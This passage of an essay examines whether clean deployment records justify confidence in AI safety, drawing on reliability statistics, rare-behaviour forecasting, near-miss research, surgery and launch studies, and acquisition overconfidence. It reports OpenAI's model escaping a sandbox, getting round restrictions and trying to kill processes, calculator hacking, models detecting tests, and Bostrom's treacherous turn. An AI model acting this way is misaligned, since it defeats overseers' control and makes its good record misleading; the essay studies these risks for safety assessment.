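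The past runs must also be a fair sample of the future ones. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer's driving to predict winter safety, and note that one test car can't sample every region where the fleet will operate. Early users of an AI model are probably a poor sample of later ones too. Employees and vetted customers have little reason to attack the model, and many people who do want to attack it get access only at general release.

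Nobody is confident that a frontier model has no dangerous faults, so the simplest version of the method doesn't apply. Bishop and colleagues describe another version, in which the assessor needs only some confidence that the failure rate is below a small value. This works well if the planned use is short enough that such a rate would probably cause no failures. Over longer periods, the prediction stops improving. An assessor who started with a limit of one failure in a thousand runs would still have to assume that rate after a billion clean runs, unless other evidence, such as simulations, justified a lower limit.

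A single mishap also destroys all the confidence the method has built up. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, when a serious accident is a strong sign that the system is far from its target. They add that fixing the fault might not help, because a machine-learning system's failure rate can go up and down after repairs without clearly improving. OpenAI's repairs after its long-running model escaped its sandbox may well have worked, but under this method the repaired system would need a new argument and a new record.

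Bishop and colleagues expect the model to help people understand what happens as operation expands, even where the numbers are unreliable. For AI developers, this probably means that they should increase exposure roughly in proportion to the record of safe deployments, and reduce exposure again after a substantial change to the system.

### Reusing evidence from another setting

When conditions change, assessors tend to reuse all of the old evidence or none of it. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) looked for a way to reuse part of it. Their example is a self-driving car that operates in one city through autumn and winter, then continues into spring and summer. The assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter, and 80% confident that its failure rate in each season is at most one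 in 10,000 driving scenarios. She wants to claim that it fails in no more than one in 1,000 summer scenarios.

After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, she can be at least 84.4% confident in that claim. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%. Those 1,000 winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving would add very little, because her prior beliefs limit how confident she can become. These include a 10% doubt about whether summer is no worse, which winter driving can't remove.

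This was a favourable case because the car stayed the same and conditions became easier, with adverse scenarios falling from 14% of the total to 9%. An AI developer that extends its record to a more capable model with wider permissions is changing the system and moving it into harder conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for future work, so their ratio of 120 per 1,000 shouldn't be applied to AI. But if a record can lose nearly nine-tenths of its value in a case this favourable, developers shouldn't assume that theirs carries over in full.

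The level of detail in the old records also matters. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) compared two assessors of a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. One assessor knows which kind of failure occurred, while the other has logs that show only that the monitor failed. As long as there are no failures, both assessors can justify the same confidence.

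After a failure, the two assessors can need very different amounts of evidence to regain confidence. In one example, the monitor makes roughly 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. The assessor with the vague logs needs about 10 billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, while the one who knows the kind of mistake needs about 10 trillion. This is because a good monitor might almost never make one of the two kinds of mistake, so a mistake of that kind is strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. The assessor with the vague logs can't tell which kind occurred.

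An AI developer could have the same problem if it logs every filter error as an "incident", whether the filter blocked a harmless question or let through instructions for a weapon. As long as no incidents are logged, nobody has reason to notice that the logs don't distinguish between these errors. Salako and Muhammad also say that their results, like those of Bishop and colleagues, apply only until the next significant update or change in the operating environment.

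### The effect of scale

Use of a model can grow far faster than a fleet of cars can. Suppose a developer runs a pilot in which an AI agent completes 10,000 tasks with no serious failure. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.03%. If customers then give the agent 100 million tasks a day, that rate would mean 30,000 serious failures a day, though the true number may be far lower, even zero.

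Under bootstrapping, where a safe record justifies a limited amount of further use, 10,000 clean runs would justify only 50,000 more, even with an unrealistically high 92% prior confidence that the agent has no dangerous faults. Customers running the agent 100 million times a day would use those up in 43 seconds. A developer could expand in stages, each five times as large as all previous use combined. It would take only six stages to reach one that covers almost four days at full volume, but each stage must last long enough for somebody to notice a failure, and some failures take months to come to light.

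At this volume, very rare failures also become routine. A model that fails once in a billion uses would fail about every ten days.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Even when a test produces no failures, the tester can learn more by looking for answers that came close. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this by estimating each test question's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a harmful answer. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a question that gets a refusal today may get a dangerous answer on the thousandth attempt. Much of the risk tends to come from the few questions with the highest probabilities.

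They find that the highest elicitation probabilities grow predictably as the number of questions increases. They convert each question's elicitation probability, p, to a score, −log(−log p). The highest score in a set of n questions then rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of n. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to estimate the highest score in a much larger set.

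The researchers tested their forecasting method on questions about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes and models, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. This is impressive for a prediction so far beyond the data, though a forecast that is nine times too low still counts as accurate by this measure. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than checking every possible harmful answer.

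Jones and colleagues changed only the number of questions, not the kind. They hope that past questions will often be a good guide to future ones, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users find new uses for more capable models. Their largest forecasts were for about a thousand times as many questions as in the test data. Going from 10,000 pilot runs to 100 million daily uses is a 10,000-fold increase on the first day.

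*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make this kind of estimate with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any tricks to get round their safety training. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully on a single attempt, but 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts. To avoid so many attempts, the researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it less safe, then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it. They also found that innocently rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a good result on one wording shows little about how the model will respond to another.

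That method requires access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes one that needs only the model's answers. It starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme behaviour, searches for similar prompts, and repeats. If one prompt in ten is kept in each of four rounds, the behaviour at the end has a probability of about one in 10,000. The researchers tested the method on two frontier models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only to measure excessively long answers. They also warn that their figures apply to an artificial set of prompts and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

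OpenAI's replay method can estimate how often a new model will misbehave in real use, because it starts from real conversations. Its typical error was a factor of 1.5, but it once predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4 when the true figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers can probably fix. Measuring rare behaviour will be harder. OpenAI says that in these experiments the method couldn't measure anything that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, a failure just too rare to measure could still happen almost 500 times. Old conversations also contain few occasions to misuse an ability that the old model lacked, and Williams and colleagues caution against relying on their results when a new model gains a very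 different set of tools.

### When good behaviour by weaker models misleads

The forecasts assume that a small sample of a model's behaviour resembles a large one and that the next model will resemble the last. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes how this could fail. Bostrom imagines decades in which self-driving cars crash less and military robots hit fewer bystanders as their software improves. People conclude from this real data that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is". Researchers then build a far more general AI, which behaves better in its sandbox as they make it more intelligent, but turns against them after they let it out.

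Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the point when an AI with bad goals stops cooperating because it has become strong enough to get its way. While it is weak, it has reason to cooperate, since people would shut it down if it didn't.

Twenty clean releases raised belief in sound controls because such a record was 2.7 times as likely with sound controls as with weak ones. But a model that behaves well only until it is powerful enough that it no longer has to would produce the same record as a trustworthy one. The multiplier is then 1, so even a thousand clean releases would not change the odds between the two.

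The argument can apply even when an AI isn't deceiving anyone. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy, and at first it can do this only by being useful and pleasant. Its behaviour improves as it becomes more intelligent, until it realises that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. It wasn't hiding this plan before then, because it hadn't thought of it.

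Bostrom also suggests that a failure could build false trust. An AI might malfunction in a way that leads engineers to believe they have learned something important. They would shut it down but trust its successor more, and the successor may have similar goals. This is far more speculative than the rest of his argument, but the engineers' reaction seems realistic enough, since people who find and fix a fault naturally feel more confident in the next version.

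Whether any current model would behave like this is unknown, but researchers can measure whether models can tell a test from real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and ordinary use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Its written reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in about 27% of cases when the test was designed to tempt it into scheming, compared with 0.02% in real use.

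Many of these tests were easy to spot because they looked like exam questions. Recognising a test isn't misbehaviour, but a model that recognises one may behave differently in it, so good results may not carry over to real use. This is a reason to give more weight to behaviour in deployment and to use tests built from real conversations, which GPT-5.2 flagged as tests about as rarely as it did the real ones. Bostrom's concern still applies, because a model could also behave well in real use while its opportunities to misbehave were small. Williams and colleagues also rely partly on models' written reasoning to detect deception, and warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

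### Whether warning signs would come first

Supporters of gradual release can argue that a treacherous turn is unlikely to come without warning. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, the first one inclined to deceive people would probably do it badly, while they could still correct it. *Treacherous Turn*, a page on the Alignment Forum, quotes a 2016 version of this argument by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who said that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". An AI with bad values would then give itself away early, which is sometimes called a "sordid stumble". The likelihood of such a stumble depends partly on how common deception is and on whether training makes models capable more easily than it makes them well-intentioned.

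Recent experience partly supports the reply. Williams and colleagues found that their replay method would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. OpenAI found before releasing GPT-5.5 that it behaved worse in simulated coding work. While only some of its staff had access to its long-running model, OpenAI also discovered that the model tended to get round restrictions. In each case, people looking for the problem could see it, and OpenAI could act on it before the next stage or the next model.

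But the reply depends on change being gradual in every respect that affects risk. A developer can improve its models in small steps and then give one of them access to customers' bank accounts all at once. The developer also has to treat a warning as evidence about its methods. If it only trains away the behaviour it saw, the next model may have the same underlying problem with fewer visible signs. Bostrom's sponsor would have had no warning to act on, because the AI behaved well until it found a better plan.

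Gradual improvement in a model can also change outcomes suddenly. For example, OpenAI's long-running model escaped a sandbox that had contained its less persistent predecessors. The sandbox's record didn't reveal the vulnerability, but an engineer who spent an hour trying to break out might have found it before the model did.

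## What people and organisations learn from success and near misses

People who have made twenty releases without an incident may draw stronger conclusions than the record supports, because they remember that nothing went wrong and have probably never calculated how little that proves. Researchers have studied such reactions in experiments and in the records of surgeons, airlines and organisations that launch rockets. In the experiments, lucky outcomes mostly reassure people. The real-world records are harder to interpret, partly because a standard method of analysing them can show learning from failure where none occurred.

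### How people judge a near miss

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or nearly failed but was saved by luck. Participants rated the manager whose mission nearly failed about as highly as the one whose mission succeeded, and clearly higher than the one whose mission failed.

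An organisation that gives managers full credit for lucky results misses a chance to learn, because the managers and their superiors then have little reason to look into what nearly went wrong.

Dillon and Tinsley also had students run a simulated Mars rover mission, for payoffs, to test what people would do themselves rather than how they rate somebody else. The students chose each day's operations and could look up information such as estimates of damage to the wheels. In one experiment, everyone saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group made riskier choices. The paragraph very probably caused this, since it was the only difference between the groups.

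Feeling safer after a near miss isn't always a mistake, since surviving a hazard is some evidence that it is smaller than people feared. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation among several others, and they attribute the riskier choices to a drop in the risk people feel, as distinct from the risk someone could calculate. The students had the failure data in front of them, and near misses still led them to take more risk. Their behaviour resembles relaxing because of a safe record more than misreading the record.

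A near miss can also make people more careful, depending on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen underestimated the danger the next time and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with varying experience of such hazards.

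People can interpret a near miss as evidence that a system is safe or that it is vulnerable. When OpenAI's long-running model issued a command to kill every process it could, the command timed out. One engineer could have concluded that the system had held up, and another that only the timeout had prevented the damage. Both would be right about the event, but only the second would look for a missing safeguard.

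Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, says that every nurse has at some point broken infection-control rules without anyone falling ill, and that many conclude small lapses are safe. They may be right about the infections they usually deal with, but that confidence becomes dangerous when a patient arrives with Ebola, which leaves much less room for error. An AI developer could be in the same position if it relied on its experience with weaker models to judge how much a half-finished safety review matters.

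AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace safety professionals, says research shows unequivocally that near misses reassure people much more often than they alarm them. That seems too strong, because much of this research comes from a small group of collaborators, and their own experiments show that interpreting a near miss differently can reverse the effect. Still, the reassuring interpretation requires less imagination, because the good outcome is the one that happened. Tinsley has since written that dysfunctional leadership sometimes stops organisations learning from near misses, but that more basic psychological factors also contribute.

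### How experience hides rare events

People can also underestimate a danger without having had any near misses, because they have seldom or never encountered it. In a 2004 study, *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Israel a series of choices between gambles. Half the students read a description of each gamble, including the probabilities. The other half saw two buttons on a screen and had to find out what each one paid by pressing it, as often as they liked, before choosing one to play for real money.

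In the problem most like a safety decision, students chose between losing three points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who read a description of the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned the odds by pressing buttons. When the rare event was good, and the choice was between a certain gain of three points and a 10% chance of winning 32, 48% of the readers took the gamble, compared with 20% of the button-pressers. In both cases, people who learned from experience chose as if the rare event were less likely than it was, while those who read about it tended to choose as if it were more likely.

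Small samples explain much of this. The students pressed about 15 times per problem, or roughly seven times per button. Someone who presses a button with a 10% chance of a large loss seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing that loss. Of the 25 students who tried that button, 12 saw the loss less often than its probability implied, and all 12 took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13.

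Small samples can mislead most people about how often a rare event happens, even when the samples are unbiased. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a source with a 10% chance of some event. About 285 of them will see it exactly twice, which is the expected number, and 323 will see it more often. But 392 will see it once or never. The imbalance grows as the event gets rarer. If 1,000 developers each had a 1% chance of a serious failure per release, about 818 would complete 20 releases without one and see nothing to worry them. The other 182 would have seen a failure in at least 5% of their releases and might well conclude that their controls were terrible. The average estimate across all the developers would still be right.

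The students also gave more weight to recent experience. When Hertwig and colleagues split each student's presses into an earlier and a later half, the later half predicted 75% of the final choices and the earlier half 59%. A rare event is unlikely to be recent, so it would lose influence even in a long record. A single bad incident may likewise have less influence on an AI developer as uneventful releases follow it.

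Researchers disagree about whether sampling is the whole explanation. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that people may simply be responding sensibly to samples in which the rare event is missing. Barron and Ursino (2013) recount this argument in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, but think that people underweight rare events even beyond this. If sampling explains everything, showing developers the zero-failure bound for their own record should correct most of the error, but this won't be enough if people also discount rare events that they have seen.

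Insiders and outsiders may also disagree partly because insiders learn about risks from experience and outsiders learn about them from descriptions. Hertwig and colleagues compare parents who read that about one child in 14,000 will have a seizure after a certain vaccine with doctors who have given it to many children and hardly ever seen one. Staff at an AI company are more like the doctors, and their critics, who read about catastrophic risks in reports, are more like the parents. Neither group has a reliable instinct for rare events, although the doctors are still right to vaccinate.

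### Rocket launches, heart surgery and airlines

Rocket launches are a good place to look for learning from failure because they are expensive, require a large organisation and have an unmistakable result. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai examined more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426, or about 9%, failed. They used a regression to predict each launch's outcome from the organisation's past results, and found that organisations with past failures were less likely to fail again.

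The lessons of failure also seemed to last longer. After one year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure, compared with 34% of what they had learned from a success. If those rates stayed constant, after three years they would still have about 70% of the lessons from failure but only 4% of those from success. The 34% figure is somewhat uncertain, because it's hard to measure how fast knowledge fades when there was little to begin with. Madsen and Desai found little significant learning from success in this industry, though they did not rule it out elsewhere, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

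strategy+business concludes that success may make organisations complacent. But failing to learn from success is different from getting worse because of it. An organisation that learned nothing from its successes would simply stay as safe as it was before.

Surgeons learned very differently. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino (2013) followed 71 surgeons in Massachusetts through ten years of a newer kind of coronary bypass, performed without stopping the heart. They counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital afterwards, which happened in 3% of the 6,516 operations they analysed. They estimated how a patient's chance of dying depended on the surgeon's past successes and failures and on those of colleagues at the same hospital. They adjusted for the patient's age and illnesses, lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals,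 and the date.

| Earlier result | Effect of one such result on the odds of the next patient dying | Effect of one standard deviation more of them on the surgeon's results |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon's own success | 0.7% lower | 46% better |
| The surgeon's own failure | 19% higher | 76% worse |
| A colleague's failure | 3.5% lower | 37.5% better |

By these estimates, it took about 24 successes to offset one death. At a death rate of 3%, a surgeon has about 32 successes for every death, so practice still modestly improved results overall. Surgeons with more past successes also coped better with their own failures. The benefit from colleagues' failures is less certain than the other effects because it passed only a looser statistical test.

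These surgeons averaged fewer than three patient deaths each, so the estimates depend on small differences in small numbers. KC and colleagues found no significant link between how many patients a surgeon had lost and how sick the surgeon's patients were. But they couldn't rule out that a surgeon's patients or working conditions had become riskier in ways the data didn't show. That would make one death more likely to follow another even if the surgeon's skill hadn't changed.

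Airlines have so few accidents that they must learn mostly from other events. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007 to show that an airline's safety improved after its own accidents and those of other airlines. It also improved after near misses with obvious signs of serious danger, but not after those that looked harmless.

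Events that look harmless may matter just as much, since the international definition of a near miss, quoted in Georgetown University's account of the study, includes anything short of an accident that "could have affected the safety of operation". Madsen told The Daily Universe (*BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety*, 2016) that airlines focus more on the kinds of risk that have caused accidents before than on those that could cause the next one. He also said that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry. If so, other industries probably overlook more of them.

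### A flaw in the usual method

The launch and surgical studies, like many others, predicted each outcome from running totals of past successes and failures. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, tested this method on random data in which nobody could have learned anything. Each simulated attempt had a 1% chance of failure, whatever had happened before. In one set of 1,000 attempts, six failed, and the regression implied that each failure had cut the chance of another by about three percentage points and that each success had made failure slightly more likely.

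This happens because the regression compares attempts that have the same number of earlier failures. The first group contains every attempt up to and including the first failure. A failure always ends its group, because the next attempt has one more earlier failure and so belongs to the next group. The attempt that fails is therefore the one with the most earlier successes in its group, which makes successes appear to lead to failure. Each new group then begins with another run of successes, which makes the failure before it appear to have reduced the risk.

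Running totals also invalidate the usual test of statistical significance. When there is no real effect, the test should give a significant result about 5% of the time, but in Bennett and Snyder's random data it did so about half the time.

The flaw can create false evidence that people learn from failure and that success makes them careless. Even random numbers could appear to show that success leads to complacency. Bennett and Snyder don't claim that the launch study is wrong, since its additional controls may have reduced the problem. But the study's main result is the one the flaw would tend to produce, so it needs support from another method.

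Bennett and Snyder used data on American liver transplants to test the usual regression for measuring learning from failure. It seemed to show strong learning, but it showed about twice as much when they replaced the real deaths with random ones. They then tried another method, looking only at whether a death within a day of one transplant affected the next few transplants at the same centre. Across more than 111,000 transplants, they found little sign that such a death led to better results. If anything, the next patient's risk of dying within a day rose by about 0.7 percentage points, from a usual level of just over 1%. Deaths further back made no clear difference.

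This method can miss slow learning because it looks only at the next few attempts. A launch organisation may spend a year redesigning a valve after an explosion, and the benefit might not show up in those attempts. The transplant data are also limited because they record which centre performed each transplant but not which surgeon.

The flaw is less of a problem for the surgical study than for the launch study, because it would make a surgeon's own failures look helpful, and KC and colleagues found that they were harmful. In the transplant study, too, one death was followed by a slightly higher chance of another. Neither study can show whether failure itself made the surgeons worse or whether the deaths had a common cause, such as a shortage of experienced nurses that month.

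The flaw may extend well beyond these studies. The committee that gave Bennett and Snyder a prize noted that research on companies' experience of acquisitions could have the same problem (quoted in Academy of Management, *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*, 2026).

### Why surgeons and launch organisations might differ

Even allowing for this flaw, launch organisations seem to learn from their failures, while surgeons seem not to. One possible reason is that surgeons get feedback more often and can refine what works a little at a time, whereas a launch organisation has to learn from a few dramatic events. But liver transplant centres also get frequent feedback, and they showed little sign of learning from deaths. *Take Your Time?*, a later study of launches from 1957 to 2017, found that repeating a task faster generally helps organisations learn, but that a slower pace is better after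 a recent failure or when the task is new or complex. Frequent feedback is therefore not always an advantage, and deploying a new AI model is a very new and complex task.

It may matter more whether people can tell what caused a failure. Schulze, Barlow and Angus write in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments* that most of the evidence that organisations learn from failure comes from settings where failures are rare and their causes are fairly clear. After a rocket is lost, investigators usually look for a faulty part, but when a patient dies after heart surgery, the surgeon can never be quite sure whether the patient was too ill to save.

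KC and colleagues' preferred explanation is that this uncertainty lets surgeons blame different things for the same death. Psychologists have found that people tend to credit their own successes to skill and blame their failures on bad luck, but do the opposite when judging others. A surgeon who blames a death on the patient's condition has no reason to change anything, while a colleague who blames the surgeon takes care not to make the same mistake. This fits the finding that colleagues' failures helped surgeons improve, while deaths at other hospitals made no difference, perhaps because surgeons never heard about them. But KC and colleagues had data only on who operated and who died, not on what surgeons thought about a death, and they say their design can't identify the mechanism.

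If blame is the explanation, the two studies may not conflict. A hospital employs both the surgeon who gets worse after a death and the colleagues who improve, so it could learn from the death even if the surgeon doesn't. KC and colleagues speculate that launch organisations may have fired the managers responsible for failures and kept the people who had watched and learned. They have no evidence that this happened, but it would also explain why Madsen and Desai found that organisations learned more from bigger failures, since a bigger failure is more likely to get a manager fired.

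Severity could matter simply because people can't ignore a disaster. Airlines improved after alarming near misses but not after mild ones. NASA likewise did little when the shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of insulation foam at launch and flew safely, but investigated exhaustively after foam destroyed Columbia. Yet surgeons did worse after a patient's death, the most severe failure a surgeon can have. Severity probably helps mainly when it makes other people investigate.

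Leaders can influence whether anyone investigates a near miss. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of NASA, co-written by Madsen, which found that staff recognised near misses more often when leaders stressed the importance of the project and of putting safety ahead of goals such as efficiency. So people's tendency to treat a lucky escape as a success can change, and near-miss reporting schemes are set up in the same hope.

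### How releasing a model differs

Surgeons and launch crews quickly find out whether they have failed, but an AI developer may not find out for months, if ever. Developers can't learn from failures they don't notice, so one with weak monitoring could learn even less than these studies suggest.

A surgeon also performs much the same operation on different patients, so what they learn from one success is useful in the next. A new AI model may have much less in common with the last one. A developer might learn a lot from its successes about running a release smoothly, such as whom to call and which tests take longest, but little about whether its risk controls will work. That could be particularly misleading, because staff would be right to feel that they were getting better at their jobs.

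Staff at an AI developer have both kinds of information that Hertwig and colleagues gave to separate groups. They can read an assessment that puts the chance of a serious failure at 1%, and they can remember twenty releases without one. The button-pressing experiment can't show which would influence them more. The rover experiment is more relevant because its students had both statistics and near misses, and the near misses still changed their choices.

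The students also had much simpler motives than an AI developer's managers do. A developer earns money by releasing a model and loses customers to competitors by delaying, so its managers have a reason to prefer the reassuring interpretation of a near miss before they have heard the details. But they also decide in groups, over weeks, with people whose job is to object. The experiments don't show whether the effect would survive that much argument, or how large it would be if it did.

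In some respects, AI developers are better placed to learn than the airlines were. Unlike surgeons, they can replay a failure as often as they like, and they record enormous numbers of minor misbehaviours. OpenAI built new tests and a new monitor after its long-running model got around restrictions, even though the damage was slight. Based on the airline study, one would expect a weaker response to an event without obvious danger. However, this is only one case, and OpenAI chose to publish it.

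AI developers may find it harder than airlines do to recognise which minor events are near misses. An airline can compare an odd engine reading with decades of crashes and see that some of them began the same way. AI developers have far fewer serious accidents to compare with, so they could easily mistake a step towards one for an ordinary bug.

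## Acquisition studies on whether past success makes companies overconfident

Studies of launches and surgery can show whether results improved after a success, but not how confident people felt. Acquisitions provide a closer measure of confidence. The buyer of a listed company usually pays a premium over its stock market value, and the size of that premium partly reflects how confident the buyer's executives are that they can make the company more valuable. If the company's stock market value is $1 billion and the buyer pays $1.4 billion, the buyer's shareholders lose money unless the buyer's managers can make the business worth at least $400 million more.

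Acquisitions are large and fairly rare, and the same executives often make several of them. Researchers can therefore follow a chief executive from one deal to the next and compare the executive's opinion of each deal with the buyer's share price. Most studies use the abnormal return, which is how much better or worse the buyer's shares did than comparable ones, either around the announcement or over several years.

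### The hubris hypothesis

Roll (1986), in *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers*, argued that overconfidence can explain why companies make takeover bids that create no value. Suppose a target's market price is exactly right, and executives at ten companies estimate its worth, some too high and some too low. Those whose estimates are too low don't bid, because the target's owners wouldn't sell for less than the market price. Only those whose estimates are too high make an offer, so every bid is a mistake even if the ten errors average out to zero.

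An executive who understood this would be suspicious of a high valuation and ask why other investors disagreed with it, whereas a hubristic executive trusts the valuation and overpays. An executive can make this mistake without being dishonest or having succeeded before. The argument is weaker if takeovers do create value, since some premiums are then justified. A researcher who sees a high premium therefore needs independent evidence of hubris before naming it as the cause.

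### Praise, pay and premiums

Mathew Hayward and Don Hambrick looked for signs of overconfidence in a 1997 study of 106 large acquisitions. They used the buyer's recent performance, recent media praise for its chief executive, and the chief executive's self-importance, judged by his or her pay relative to that of the next-highest-paid executive. They also combined the three into a single score. *Toads and acquisitions* (2008), a blog post by a former colleague of Hayward's, explains that they measured praise by counting favourable articles in publications such as the Financial Times and Business Week. The post's title refers to a 1981 comparison by the investor Warren Buffett, who wrote that many acquirers think of themselves as princesses whose kisses can turn toads into princes, but that he had seen very few succeed.

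All of these measures were associated with higher premiums. The link was stronger when many of the directors were company insiders and when the chief executive also chaired the board. Inside directors usually report to the chief executive in their ordinary jobs, so they may not want to say that a deal the chief executive favours is too expensive.

On average, the buyers' shareholders lost money, and they lost more when hubris and premiums were higher. The larger losses are evidence against the explanation that chief executives with good records could afford to pay more because they were better at running the companies they bought. If that were true, shareholders should have done at least as well out of the expensive deals as out of the cheaper ones.

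The study still doesn't directly measure what anyone believed. A company that has recently done well also has more cash and more valuable shares to spend, so it may be careless about price without overestimating its own ability. The study also measures success in business generally rather than in earlier acquisitions. Researchers had to follow the same executives over time to find out whether successful deals lead to worse ones.

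### Taking credit for luck

*Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?* (Billett and Qian, 2008) examined the acquisition histories of individual chief executives. On average, announcements of their first deals had no effect on the buyer's share price, while announcements of later deals lowered it. Executives whose earlier deals had gone well were more likely to buy again, but their good record did not prevent the losses on later deals. Executives who were born overconfident would be expected to overpay on their first deals too. Billett and Qian concluded that executives become overconfident, according to Newswise's *Researchers Link Questionable Mergers to CEO Arrogance*.

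*Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?* (INFORMS, 2008) attributes executives' overconfidence in acquisitions to self-attribution bias, the habit of putting success down to skill and failure down to bad luck, which KC and colleagues also suspected in surgeons. In this account, executives overestimate their negotiating skills and overlook the part luck played in a good deal. They then buy again at a price that only great skill would justify.

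Executives who dismiss their failures as bad luck can grow more confident even from a mediocre record, as an invented example shows. Suppose skilled executives succeed in 60% of their deals and unskilled ones in 40%. An executive who starts at even odds of being skilled, and then has five successes and five failures, should still be at even odds, because the results cancel out. But if the executive dismisses the failures as bad luck, each success multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the executive ends up 88% sure of being skilled.

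Executives might also make bad acquisitions knowingly, since running a bigger company usually brings more pay and prestige. Billett and Qian think this is unlikely to be the main reason. Science 2.0's *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?* reports that executives changed their own shareholdings before deals in a way consistent with overconfidence about the results. An executive who expected a deal to hurt the share price would have good reason to sell.

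None of this shows that an early success caused the later losses. Executives may have bought the best targets first, and returns can fall from deal to deal for reasons unrelated to confidence.

### Superstitious learning

Executives can also be wrong about whether a deal succeeded. In *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*, Zollo (2009) argues that this makes it particularly hard to learn from large, rare decisions. The term "superstitious learning" goes back to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who dropped food into pigeons' cages at regular intervals regardless of what the birds did. The pigeons started repeating whatever they had been doing when the food first appeared, such as walking in circles. Levitt and March applied the idea to organisations in 1988, defining superstitious learning as what happens when people feel sure they have learned something but have misunderstood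 how their actions led to the results.

In *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, an earlier version of the study, Zollo (2005) observes that experience builds both competence and confidence. If confidence grows faster than competence, a company falls into what he calls a "confidence trap". He thinks this is most likely when results are hard to judge, because managers who can't tell how well they have done may judge their skill by how much experience they have.

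Banc One, an American bank, may have made this mistake. It had often moved the banks it bought onto its own computer systems. But when it bought a bank in Colorado that was already changing systems, it relied on its usual routines, and a long period of instability followed. Intel, by contrast, copies its existing chip factories down to the colour of the walls, because its managers aren't sure what makes them work so well.

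To test for confidence traps, Zollo surveyed the 250 largest American bank holding companies in 1996. Managers rated each of their bank's past acquisitions on a scale from "many problems" to "great". The final analysis covered 167 acquisitions by 29 banks. For each acquisition, Zollo compared the proportion of the bank's earlier deals that managers considered successful with the bank's stock returns over the next three years, relative to companies of similar size and valuation.

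The managers' ratings of their deals barely correlated with those returns (0.06). The more of their earlier acquisitions managers considered successful, the worse the next one did. At the average bank, managers considered about half of their earlier deals successful. At a bank where they considered about 86% successful, which is one standard deviation higher, three-year returns were about 21 percentage points lower.

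The effect also depended on the kind of experience the bank had. The table gives the results of Zollo's fullest statistical model, with the other characteristics held at their averages.

| Type of bank | Difference in three-year returns for one standard deviation more perceived success |
|---|---|
| Average, with about 11 earlier acquisitions | 14 points lower |
| More experienced, with about 21 earlier acquisitions | 32 points lower |
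| More varied earlier acquisitions | No difference |
| More manuals, checklists and planning tools | 5 points higher |

Experience made the problem worse, as we would expect from a confidence trap. Writing down how to manage a deal seemed to remove the problem, perhaps because managers then had to explain their reasoning and compare their accounts of what had happened. The 5-point difference in the last row is too small to distinguish from zero. Careful banks may also have written more manuals and chosen their acquisitions more sensibly.

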